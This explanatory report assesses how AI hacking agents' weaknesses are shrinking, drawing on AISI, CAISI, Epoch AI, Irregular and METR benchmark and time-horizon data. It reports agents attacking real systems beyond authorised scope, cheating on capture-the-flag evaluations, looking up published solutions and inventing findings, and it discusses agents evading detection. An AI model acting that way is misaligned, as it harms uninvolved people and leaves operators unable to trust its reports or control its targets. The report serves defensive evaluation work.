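# Which limitations of AI hacking agents are fading with newer models

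## Hacking agents and the weaknesses reported in them

A hacking agent is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that runs tools and commands in a loop to pursue an attack goal with little or no human help. Security firms use these agents for penetration testing, in which an organisation pays someone to break into its systems and report the weaknesses. Criminals and intelligence services can use the same software against people who haven't agreed to it. Schneier writes in *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* that most of today's AI systems, including many that are far from the most advanced, can carry out attacks automatically, though all of them do better when skilled people use them.

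Researchers who tested early agents often reported that they lost track of long tasks, made up results, got stuck in loops and set off alarms. Models have improved a great deal since, but a better score on a hacking test can have several causes, and the tests barely measure some of these weaknesses.

### How an agent works

The software around the model, called its scaffold, first sends the model a text that sets out the goal, the available tools and any rules. The model replies with a command. The scaffold runs the command on a computer, adds the output (such as a list of machines, an error message or the contents of a file) to a record of the run, and sends that record back to the model. This repeats until the agent reaches the goal, the model stops, or the run hits a limit. Some scaffolds also keep notes for the model or split the job among several helper agents.

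The model retains from earlier turns only what the scaffold passes back to it, and its context window limits how much text it can take in at once. A single network scan can return thousands of lines, so in a long attack the scaffold has to cut or summarise text and may lose an important detail. When a run fails, it is therefore hard to tell whether the model or the scaffold was at fault. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) treats the model, the scaffold (which it calls the harness), the tools and the degree of autonomy together as the real unit of risk.

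Booz Allen lists seven stages that an intrusion into an organisation's network usually passes through: gathering information about the target, getting into one machine, making that access stable, obtaining passwords or keys, gaining higher privileges on the system, moving to other machines, and achieving the objective. The objective is typically control of the domain, the central system that manages the network's accounts. Later stages depend on what the attacker found in earlier ones, so an agent that forgets a password it found in the second hour may be unable to continue in the tenth.

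### How evaluators test agents

A capture-the-flag (CTF) task is a self-contained hacking puzzle in which an agent must find a secret string, the flag, hidden in a deliberately vulnerable program or machine. The *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*, a set of such tasks, fixes the string in advance and limits the number of turns. A cyber range is a larger environment, a simulated computer network in which an agent can attempt a whole multi-step attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested advanced models since November 2023 according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, built a range that imitates a corporate network, where an attack takes 32 steps from reconnaissance to full takeover.

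Every attempt has a token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write, counted in tokens (words or fragments of words). AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges. The results of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that AISI tested in April 2026, were still improving at that limit. A model with a low score may therefore have been able to do better with a larger budget.

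Models also behave differently from one run to the next, so evaluators repeat a task and report a success rate. Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. Because the sample is so small, this result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

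Developers safeguard the models they deploy by training them to refuse harmful requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and checking who holds an account. A model that refuses to write an exploit (code that uses a software weakness to gain unauthorised access) may still be able to write one, so evaluators cannot infer the limits of its ability from a refusal. Safeguards also depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and AISI warns that users can remove its safeguards and run copies on private systems that cannot be monitored.

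### The baseline of March 2026

On 30 March 2026, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Why Cyber Defenders Need to Be Ready for Frontier AI*, a joint post by Paul J and Alan Steer. The NCSC is the part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ that advises organisations on cyber defence. The post includes a dated list of what attacking agents did badly, which makes it a useful baseline for judging newer models. AISI's notice of the post, *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, presents it mainly as a guide to what AI can do for defenders.

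The list is based on tests of seven models released before March 2026. *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, a reference page that summarises the post, gives the figures. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, finished 9.8 of the 32 steps on average, and 15.6 when AISI let it run longer. Its best run reached 22, and no model completed the attack. A full attempt cost about £65. The models did much worse on another range, which imitated an industrial control system, although the newest models were the first to make consistent progress there.

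Paul J and Steer named five limits: gaps in specialist knowledge, poor coordination of steps, lost context, inconsistency between runs, and activity that defenders could detect. Another summary of the post, *Frontier AI Powers Offensive Cyber Ops at Scale*, lists the same five and adds that some runs hit processing limits, so the scores may understate what the models could do. Studies of individual agents report two more weaknesses, getting stuck in loops and inventing findings. Incidents in the summer of 2026 showed an eighth, poor judgement of scope.

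The knowledge gaps were in reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), cryptography and malware development, where models have less text to learn from. *PentestAgent* (2024), a paper on an early penetration-testing agent, had already reported exploits that required more specialist knowledge than a language model might have. The agent relied on a human expert for these.

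Agents can manage individual steps and still fail to combine them. Irregular, a company that measures the hacking abilities of AI models, built *CyScenarioBench* around this problem. Its researchers describe models that write code or analyse a network well but fail when they have to put such tasks in sequence, follow a branching plan or repair their own errors. *From Capabilities to Performance* (2025) reports that performance dropped sharply on multi-step work, especially for Google's Gemini and an agent called AutoAttacker. Every model tested failed at attacks that required it to react to live network traffic.

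An agent that is reliable at each step can still often fail a long chain of steps. If it completes each step with probability $p$, independently and without retries, it completes 32 steps with probability $p^{32}$, which is 19% at 95% per step and 72% at 99%. Real agents do retry, and real steps vary in difficulty, but a modest gain in reliability per step can still look like a sudden leap when the test is a whole attack.

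Lost context and loops often occur together. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, analysed 28 penetration-testing systems and ran five of them on three benchmarks. The agents spent too much effort on unpromising lines of attack and used up their context before they could finish. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the lack of one skill, keeping a running estimate of how hard a task is, without which the agents had no good reason to drop it.

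An invented finding is a result that the agent reports without support, such as a password that does not work or a vulnerability that does not exist. The *PentestAgent* developers found that one such error could lead to others. Their agent would get a command wrong, conclude that the exploit had a bug, and debug the exploit instead of the command. To address this, they reduced the randomness of the model's output and ran the exploit several times.

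That remedy is also relevant to inconsistency. In the March tests, the same model given the same time could produce very different outcomes. Opus 4.6, for example, averaged 15.6 steps but reached 22 in its best run. The average might reassure a defender, but an attacker who can try again will care more about the best run.

Paul J and Steer reported that AI attacks set off noticeable security alerts, which an organisation with effective monitoring could catch. But AISI acknowledged in its account of the Mythos test that its ranges did not penalise models for triggering alerts. The alerts therefore don't show that the models are unable to attack without triggering them.

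Agents sometimes act outside their scope, the set of systems that a tester has permission to attack. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026. AISI disclosed that agents in one of its own routine tests took sustained action against real people and organisations without authorisation. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, called such events a "serious reminder of the risks AI capabilities pose", according to UKTN's *NCSC concerned over ‘unsanctioned actions’ of frontier AI models* (2026). Breaking out of a test shows some skill, but it is still a limitation because operators cannot rely on an agent that attacks targets they did not choose.

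### What would count as fading

A weakness can shrink because developers train a better model, or because they use reasoning training, mainly reinforcement learning, to teach a model to work through a problem at length before it acts. It can also shrink because an evaluator allows more computing power per attempt, a programmer writes a better scaffold around an unchanged model, or the price falls, which doesn't change the agent but lets an attacker run it more often. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^n$, so a 30% success rate becomes 83% over five attempts. An attacker can therefore make up for an agent's inconsistency by running it repeatedly, though on a monitored network each failure gives the defenders another chance to notice.

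Only a comparison on the same tasks, with the same token budget, scaffold and number of attempts, can show that a weakness is fading in newer models. In the March figures, the newer model finished 9.8 of the 32 steps without extra running time, a large gain over the best model of eighteen months earlier, which finished fewer than 2. With extra running time the newer model reached 15.6, but those additional 5.8 steps came from more computing, so they are not evidence that the weakness is fading.

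The state of the target also affects test results. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the policy institute RAND, reports that one model exploited the progress a different model had already made on a system, which saved time and money. A tester who forgot to reset the network between models would credit the second model with the first one's work. Another weakness affects measures of time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model finishes with a stated probability. Estimates of the human time can differ for the same task. The March post put it at about 14 hours for the 32-step attack, and AISI's account of the Mythos test put it at around 20.

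| Weakness | In the March 2026 post? | Sign of fading on an unchanged test |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in specialist knowledge | Yes | The agent solves more tasks in reverse engineering, cryptography and malware analysis |
| Poor chaining of steps | Yes | It completes more of a multi-step attack |
| Lost context | Yes | It still uses early findings late in a run |
| Loops | No | It spends less of its budget on dead ends |
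| Invented findings | No | Fewer of its reported results conflict with the logs |
| Inconsistency between runs | Yes | Repeated attempts end more alike, at the same or a higher average |
| Detectable activity | Yes | It sets off fewer alerts for the same progress |
| Poor judgement of scope | No | It takes fewer actions against systems it has no permission to touch |

### Two positions

On one view, unreliability is an engineering gap that closes with each generation of models. Paul J and Steer wrote of the limitations they listed, "These aren't permanent barriers", and noted that modest extra processing time or some human help could already bring substantial gains. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, made a more general argument in September 2026. Martin reports that he cited a maxim of the security researcher Halvar Flake: "All offensive problems are technical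 problems". If Flake is right, machines can keep getting better at attack without much help from institutions or human judgement.

Several developments since March favour this view. Irregular's researchers, who had documented the failures of chaining, write in *Introducing SOLVE+* that models can now chain single tasks into full operations. On 1 December 2026 the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two models had solved AISI's hardest range, which contained no planted flaw. fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* reports that one model broke into the hardened network on every run, a result directly relevant to the reported inconsistency.

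Deng and colleagues distinguish failures that better tools and prompts readily fix from failures of planning and keeping track. They found that the planning failures had largely the same cause whichever model they used, which counts against simply waiting for the next model. Their own solution still relied on engineering. They built a new agent, PentestGPT v2, that estimates difficulty as it plans.

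People who hold the opposing view can accept nearly all of this for knowledge, chaining and context, but they argue that judgement and stealth are a different kind of problem. An agent either finds a flag or does not, so developers can train on the outcome and evaluators can score it. Stealth depends on who is watching and how they respond, and good judgement depends on what the operator wanted and had permission to do, so a test on a range that nobody is watching measures neither. The RAND researchers want evaluations to go beyond CTF tasks and passive targets and include active defenders, which are people or programs that watch a network during an attack and respond to it. After the Mythos test, AISI could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. On the opposing view, rising scores on undefended networks are weak evidence about stealth, and an agent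 that gains skill without judgement can do more damage when it strays.

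## Capture-the-flag scores and the ceiling they have reached

CTF tasks give the longest record of how hacking agents have changed. AISI has scores for models as old as GPT-3.5 Turbo, from November 2022. The best models' success rate on AISI's hardest tasks rose from zero to nearly three-quarters in about a year. Scores on several older and easier tests are already too high to show further improvement.

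### AISI's four tiers

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the 70 tasks that AISI uses to compare models over time, sorted by how much experience a person would need to solve them. Eighteen suit a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst who knows little about security. Another 25 are at apprentice level (one to three years of experience), 19 at practitioner level (three to ten years) and 8 at expert level (more than ten). The full suite of 96 tasks includes reverse engineering and cryptography, two of the three subjects in which models were weak according to the March 2026 post.

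In late 2023, the best models solved fewer than 9% of the apprentice tasks. AISI put the rate at just over 10% in early 2024 and 50% in 2025. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert task before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. A newer version of Mythos Preview later did better still on AISI's cyber tests.

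Not all of that rise came from better models. For the two lower tiers, AISI allowed every model up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, so those scores are fairly comparable across generations. For the two upper tiers it allowed 50 million, and its chart of those results starts with models from August 2025, so the 73% and the earlier zero probably come from different token budgets. AISI also raised a model's score by nearly 10 percentage points on a set of development tasks by using a better scaffold. The expert tier is also so small that a single task is worth 12.5 points in the 70-task version.

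GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in the same month as Mythos Preview, was one of the strongest models AISI had tested on its cyber tasks. By late November 2026, AISI had not published a post devoted to the CTF scores of any newer closed model (one whose parameters the developer keeps private).

Irregular used its own narrow tasks to test a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on every attempt in two of the three task groups, simulated network attacks and vulnerability research. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded on 94% and 85% of attempts, respectively. OpenAI's next model can't score higher on those two groups, so they can't be used to show that it is better.

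### The public benchmarks

AISI and Irregular keep most of their tasks private, but academic groups have published others that anyone can run. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gathers results from many of these in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

| Benchmark | Contents | What the agent must do |
|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | A suite of CTF tasks | Find the flag |
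| Cybench | 40 professional-level CTF tasks from four competitions | Find the flag |
| CVE-Bench | 40 web applications with known vulnerabilities | Achieve any one of eight effects, such as reading files or gaining privileges |
| CyberGym | 1,507 past vulnerabilities in real software | Crash the vulnerable version but not the repaired one |
| ExploitBench | 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome | Climb a ladder of 16 capabilities, ending in control over what code runs |
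| ExploitGym | 898 vulnerabilities in V8, the Linux kernel and ordinary programs | Run code of its own choosing |

Epoch AI judges that Mythos Preview essentially saturated Cybench and CyberGym, scoring about as high as the tests allow. Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, scored 74% on CyberGym. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models, now lists Cybench and CVE-Bench as historical benchmarks.

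Scores reported for the same benchmark are not always comparable. OpenAI runs 34 of CVE-Bench's 40 applications and makes the test harder by withholding the source code and any description of the flaw. If a public benchmark ends up in a model's training data, a high score may also partly reflect memorization.

CAISI's own CTF results come closer to comparing models on equal terms. CAISI tested models on 285 difficult challenges from a training platform at Arizona State University, and reported that Opus 4.6 solved 46% and GPT-5.5, about two months newer, solved 71%. Each model had the same simple scaffold and token budget, so the difference must come mainly from the models.

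A newer model is not always much better, though. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), Anthropic's Opus 4.8 solved 48% of the same set, barely more than Opus 4.6 and within the margin of error. The Opus line made almost no progress on these puzzles during months when the best score rose by 25 points. Refusals may have held Opus 4.8 back a little, because CAISI had the filters around the model switched off but left its refusal training in place.

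### Why a test stops being informative

CAISI combines results from different tests using item response theory, a method from school examinations that treats AI models as students and tasks as questions. Model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the probability that the model solves the task is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points of ability multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If a model solves half the tasks on a test where all are equally hard, a model 400 points stronger has odds of 10 to 1 and solves 91%. Another 400 points raises the odds to 100 to 1 and the score to 99%. These equal gains in ability add 41 percentage points to the score the first time and only 8 the second. On a test with 40 tasks and one attempt at each, a difference of 8 percentage points could easily be luck.

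Faulty tasks lower the ceiling further. About 5% of CyberGym's vulnerabilities have descriptions too vague to identify the bug, so Epoch AI treats 95% as a perfect score. It suspects the real ceiling is lower still, because the instructions do not make clear that only the described bug counts. Anthropic has reported that leading models can crash the target program in more than 95% of cases when any bug counts. Some CyberGym failures may therefore be cases where the agent found a real bug other than the one described.

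ExploitGym has a much lower ceiling for a different reason. Its developers did not limit it to vulnerabilities that an attacker can use to run code, and they told Epoch AI that perhaps 60% to 70% can be used that way. Epoch AI therefore treats 65%, or about 584 of the 898 vulnerabilities, as the maximum score. An agent that exploited 292 would have a raw score of 33%, which is half of the estimated maximum.

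Some practitioners gave up on public tests well before Mythos Preview. David Slater, a co-founder of Armadin, which sells continuous attack testing by AI, said his company had found the tests "totally saturated" by the last quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). Armadin's agents had passed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. But Armadin had given them additional training and human expertise, so their results are weak evidence of how a released model performs with a basic scaffold. Opus 4.6 still failed more than half of CAISI's set, which is also public, in 2026.

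### How GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview came to look equal

On CAISI's CTF set, GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% and Mythos Preview 65.6%. Each figure has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Mythos Preview led on ExploitBench, with 57.2% to GPT-5.5's 40.7%. Those scores each have a standard error of about 1 point, so the gap is far too large to be chance.

CAISI's version of ExploitBench gives the agent a vulnerable copy of V8, rather than a puzzle, along with the patch that fixes the flaw. The agent has to build the most powerful exploit it can with V8's standard protections switched on. It earns credit for each step, from reaching the faulty code and causing a crash, through reading and writing memory at will, to arbitrary code execution, which means making the program run whatever the attacker wants. ExploitGym is much larger, but it switches those protections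 off and gives credit only for arbitrary code execution. It came out of a collaboration directed by the University of California, Berkeley, according to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026).

Epoch AI gives two reasons why people had thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equally capable. Many of the benchmarks first used to compare them were close to saturated. Some evaluators had also tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger version that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April.

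Saturation is a good explanation for the Cybench and CyberGym scores, but it fits CAISI's CTF set less well. A score of 70% leaves plenty of room for improvement unless a large share of the tasks is broken, and CAISI doesn't report that. It seems likelier that the two models differ more in building exploits than in solving puzzles. Opus 4.8's results also suggest this, since it trailed GPT-5.5 by 22 points on the CTF set but by fewer than 3 on ExploitBench. A model can improve at one part of hacking while hardly improving at another.

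Partial credit also has drawbacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench without once reaching arbitrary code execution, while the strongest models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. An attacker who needs a working exploit would care more about how often a model reaches code execution than about its percentage score.

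### Epoch AI's combined index

When single tests saturate, evaluators can still compare models by combining many tests into one scale. Epoch AI built such an index from about fifteen cyber benchmarks, old and new, and fitted a straight line to the scores of leading models since early 2025. In April 2026, Mythos Preview reached a level that the earlier trend predicted for about November, which put it about 7 months ahead, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

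Both models therefore beat the trend, Mythos Preview probably by more, although the intervals overlap. Much of its lead came from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's cyber ranges and an Anthropic test that uses smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency).

The index mixes several kinds of score. Most of its components measure the average success rate of a single attempt, but OpenAI's CTF results count a task as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds, and Anthropic's smart-contract results allow 8 attempts. A model can score higher on those two components without becoming more reliable. Another component, from Microsoft, measures defensive work. The index is good evidence that models are getting better at hacking tasks in general, but it cannot show which specific weaknesses have shrunk.

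Most of the components also measure exploitation, in which the agent already knows about a flaw and has to use it. Epoch AI found much weaker evidence of a jump in discovering flaws. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for them, and older models might have found many of the same bugs with that much funding. In curl, a widely used and heavily audited program that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability.

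Irregular's FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, is a better test of discovery because nobody plants a vulnerability for the agent to find. Some challenges require the agent to find a new flaw, and others accept a known one. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 challenges and GPT-6 Astra solved 86, but neither solved any in the hardest category, Elite. Irregular's other difficulty labels are a rough guide, since GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the Easy, Medium and Hard challenges (14%, 15% and 17%). Still, the rise from 34 to 86 on an unchanged test is strong evidence of progress. GPT-6 Astra left 140 challenges unsolved, so the test can still measure improvement in the next model.

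### How far open-weight models trail

Developers cannot enforce safeguards on open-weight models, so it matters how soon these models catch up with closed ones. AISI measures the delay by finding the closed model that an open-weight model matches and counting the months between their releases.

By that measure, the best open-weight models of mid-2026 trailed by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well on the CTF tasks as Opus 4.6, released that February, at all four levels of difficulty. CAISI used different tests and also placed GLM-5.2's cyber ability near that of Opus 4.6. On AISI's cyber ranges, GLM-5.2 did only as well as Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of almost 7 months. AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because it has fewer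 ranges than CTF tasks.

A later estimate is at the upper end of AISI's range. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used Epoch AI's index and found that GLM-5.3, a successor to GLM-5.2, scored as well as closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave the same figure in *The Epoch Brief* in October. AISI and Epoch AI used different tests, so the later estimate does not show that the gap has widened again.

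How far a model appears to trail the leaders can depend heavily on the choice of tests. V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, looked about 2 months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek selected and about 8 months behind on CAISI's tests, which covered five subjects including cybersecurity. AISI looked only at narrow hacking tasks and matched V4 Pro with a model 5 months older.

All of AISI's comparisons match open-weight models with closed models from before the April 2026 jump. AISI says these comparisons do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat that jump as quickly. Kimi K3, released in July, had not yet repeated it in exploit development, where it scored 0 out of 41.

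### What a flag can show

The evidence of fading is strongest for gaps in specialist knowledge. Newer models do much better on AISI's expert tasks, CAISI's fixed-budget comparison and ExploitBench, all of which test skills that the March post listed as weak or that few people have. However, AISI publishes its results by difficulty, not by subject, so a high average could still hide a gap in, say, cryptography.

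A model can also know about security without being able to use that knowledge. Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, found that models answered about 70% of security questions correctly but succeeded only 20% to 40% of the time in contests where they had to attack opponents while repairing their own systems. Newer models have probably surpassed those scores, but the gap still shows why exploit tests are better evidence of hacking ability than quizzes.

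The same scores are much weaker evidence about inconsistency. A model can average 73% by solving 73% of tasks on every attempt and never solving the others, or by having a 73% chance of solving each task on each attempt. The first model is perfectly consistent, so running it again gains an attacker nothing. The second would solve more than 99% of the tasks at least once in five attempts. Evaluators would have to publish the results of repeated attempts for each task to show which kind of model they tested.

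CTF tasks are self-contained, so they barely test chaining or memory. One kind of score is a poor substitute for another. Kimi K3 never achieved code execution on ExploitBench, but it completed AISI's 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts.

Capture-the-flag scores also don't show how an agent found the flag. An agent that wasted most of its budget on dead ends gets the same credit as one that went straight to the answer. An invented flag scores zero, the same as admitting failure, so the score would not reflect a fall in false reports. Agents also get some flags by cheating, which AISI found in all of its cyber evaluations.

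CTF tasks seldom measure stealth. Irregular's narrow tasks are a partial exception, because the third group tests evasion. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on those tasks 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. GPT-6 Astra solved all but two of the 22 narrow tasks at least once. Both unsolved tasks were evasion tasks, since it had perfect scores in the other groups.

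## How long a hacking task models can finish

A time horizon measures a model's ability by the length of task it can finish, counted in the time an expert would need. It is the most direct test of the complaint that agents fail at long tasks. Between November 2025 and February 2026, AISI lowered its estimate of how long the time horizon for hacking takes to double from 8 months to 4.7 months. Two models released in April 2026 improved on the faster rate, and they came close to the limit of what AISI's tasks can measure.

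### From expert times to a horizon

METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, developed the method for software tasks. It hires professionals with an average of about five years of experience, gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the length of most tasks as the geometric mean of the professionals' times on successful attempts. (The geometric mean of 1 hour and 4 hours is 2 hours, so one slow professional distorts it less than they would an ordinary average.) An agent attempts each task six times, within a limit on tokens and time. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating and rescore them where necessary.

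METR fits a logistic curve to the results. CAISI uses a curve of the same shape to compare models, but METR replaces the difficulty of a task with the time it takes an expert. If $t$ is that time, the probability of success is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-b(\log_2 h_{50} - \log_2 t)}}$$

where $h_{50}$ is the 50% horizon. When $t$ equals $h_{50}$, the exponent is zero and the model succeeds half the time. The slope $b$ sets how quickly success falls off: each doubling of the task's length multiplies the odds of success by $e^{-b}$. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so at the 80% horizon the expression $b(\log_2 h_{50} - \log_2 t)$ must equal $\ln 4$, which gives

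$$h_{80} = h_{50} \times 2^{-\ln 4/b}$$

A model can become more reliable on shorter tasks while its 50% horizon stays the same. For example, a model with a 50% horizon of 3 hours and a slope of 0.6 has an 80% horizon of about 36 minutes. It solves about 65% of 90-minute tasks and 35% of 6-hour tasks. If the slope were 1.2 with the same 50% horizon, the 80% horizon would be about 81 minutes.

A horizon of 3 hours refers to tasks that take people about 3 hours. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and an agent's chance of success on any one of them can be much higher or lower. METR found that GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

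Rerunning an unreliable agent can therefore help an attacker only on the mixed third of tasks, which could raise the share solved to about two-thirds at most. The model can't do the remaining third, and those tasks account for much of what looks like inconsistency in its average score.

### AISI's estimates for hacking

AISI applies the method to its narrow cyber tasks, the self-contained puzzles behind its four tiers of difficulty. It gives every model the same simple scaffold and 2.5 million tokens per task, and focuses on the 80% horizon. For example, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI estimates that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (released September 2025) would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, as long as they resemble the tasks in the suite.

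To find the doubling time, AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the most capable models at each date. A horizon that starts at $h_0$ and doubles every $T$ months reaches $h_0 \times 2^{m/T}$ after $m$ months. AISI estimated $T$ at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026, with the later estimate counting from late 2024, when reasoning models appeared.

A 16-minute horizon would grow in a year to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one. After two years, it would be about 2 hours at the slower rate and more than 9 hours at the faster one. A defender who planned around the November figure would therefore expect an agent that can handle a short puzzle, but under the February figure the agent could do a full day's work.

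Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. The improvement is clearest on the six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the 2.5-million-token cap. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap.

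Those results are good evidence that two of the reported weaknesses have shrunk a great deal for self-contained tasks of up to about 12 hours, the longest in the suite. An agent that got lost, looped or gave up on long tasks could not solve a set of eight-hour problems every time, and neither could an agent whose results varied widely between attempts.

Older results are less encouraging about reliability. AISI's 8-month estimate applied to both the 50% and the 80% horizon, and METR also finds very similar trends at the two levels. In the formula above, the ratio of $h_{80}$ to $h_{50}$ depends only on the slope $b$. If both horizons double at the same pace, the slope stays the same, and each new model's reliability falls as gradually as the last one's, but at longer task lengths. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 may have broken this pattern, but AISI's tasks are too short to show how sharply the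 two models' reliability would fall.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) estimates that the best models have an 80% horizon of roughly 2 hours with the 2.5-million-token cap. That is already longer than the 94 minutes projected above, but the comparison exaggerates the speed-up because Sonnet 4.5 was weaker at hacking than the best models of its time.

With 50 million tokens per task, the estimate rises to about 14 hours. The trend for models released over the past year is also about 60% steeper at this larger budget. If the doubling time for those models were still 4.7 months at the smaller budget, it would be about 2.9 months at the larger one. AISI considers the doubling rate to depend partly on the budget the evaluator chooses. As of late November 2026, AISI had not published a newer time horizon for hacking, so its series does not cover models such as GPT-6 Astra.

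### Other measurements of hacking and software

Sean Peters, a software engineer, had already applied the method to hacking in a self-funded study, *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025). The study combined five sets of tasks, ranging from terminal commands that take an expert half a second to a CTF task that took the first successful team 25 hours. The best models had a 50% success rate on tasks that take an expert six minutes, and the task length they could handle at that success rate doubled about every five months.

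Peters acknowledged that these numbers were rough. An AI model helped estimate most of the task lengths, each model had one attempt per task, and CTF attempts ended after 15 or 25 tool calls. Many of the tasks had almost certainly been in the models' training data. Several times Peters caught models searching the web for published solutions, and then restricted their network access. The small model o4-mini did slightly better than the larger o3, which Peters thought was most likely noise.

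By November 2025, Peters and Jack Payne were reviving the work. Peters (2025) announced this in *Extending cyber task horizons* and named the single attempts as one of the earlier work's clear limitations. Grants for Peters's move into AI safety research led to the founding of Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit (Peters, *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*). Lyptus repeated the exercise with ten professional security practitioners and 291 tasks.

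The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports Lyptus's results. The horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, both from February 2026, had 50% horizons of about 3 hours with a budget of 2 million tokens. GPT-5.3 Codex reached 10.5 hours with 10 million tokens, so Lyptus suspects it is still underestimating the rate of progress. Open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months, which is one doubling time, so their horizons were about half as long.

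Time horizons from different studies are hard to compare, and putting these two studies on one chart would greatly overstate the pace of progress. The best horizon went from 6 minutes for o4-mini, released in April 2025, to 3 hours for Opus 4.6 ten months later. That is a thirtyfold rise, but doubling every 5.7 months would give only a factor of about 3.4 over the same period. Most of the difference must come from changes in the tests, such as better time estimates and looser limits on the agent. Growth rates measured within one study are still informative.

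Models have longer time horizons on software tasks than on hacking tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, four times Lyptus's figure for hacking. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true ratio could be less than 2 or more than 20. Peters found a ratio of about ten in 2025, but the estimates are too uncertain to conclude that hacking is catching up with software.

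Part of the old gap probably came from how each project timed people. For one of the five sets, Peters used "first blood" times, which are how long the fastest team in a competition took, and based the estimates for other CTF tasks on them. The fastest team is quicker than a typical expert, so these times make the tasks look shorter and the horizons lower. Peters agreed with a reader that this could explain much of the difference from METR. METR's times are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about each task than a professional who does similar work every day.

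The growth rates are closer. AISI calculates from METR's data that the 80% horizon for software has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months with Mythos Preview included. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that METR's series has recently grown about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), compared with about threefold a year before 2024 (doubling every 7.6 months). The post also predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending.

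| Series | Tasks | Doubling time | Horizon of the best models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, 2025 | Five hacking datasets | About 5 months | 6 minutes at 50% |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | 291 hacking tasks | 9.8 months since 2019; 5.7 since 2024 | About 3 hours at 50%, with 2 million tokens |
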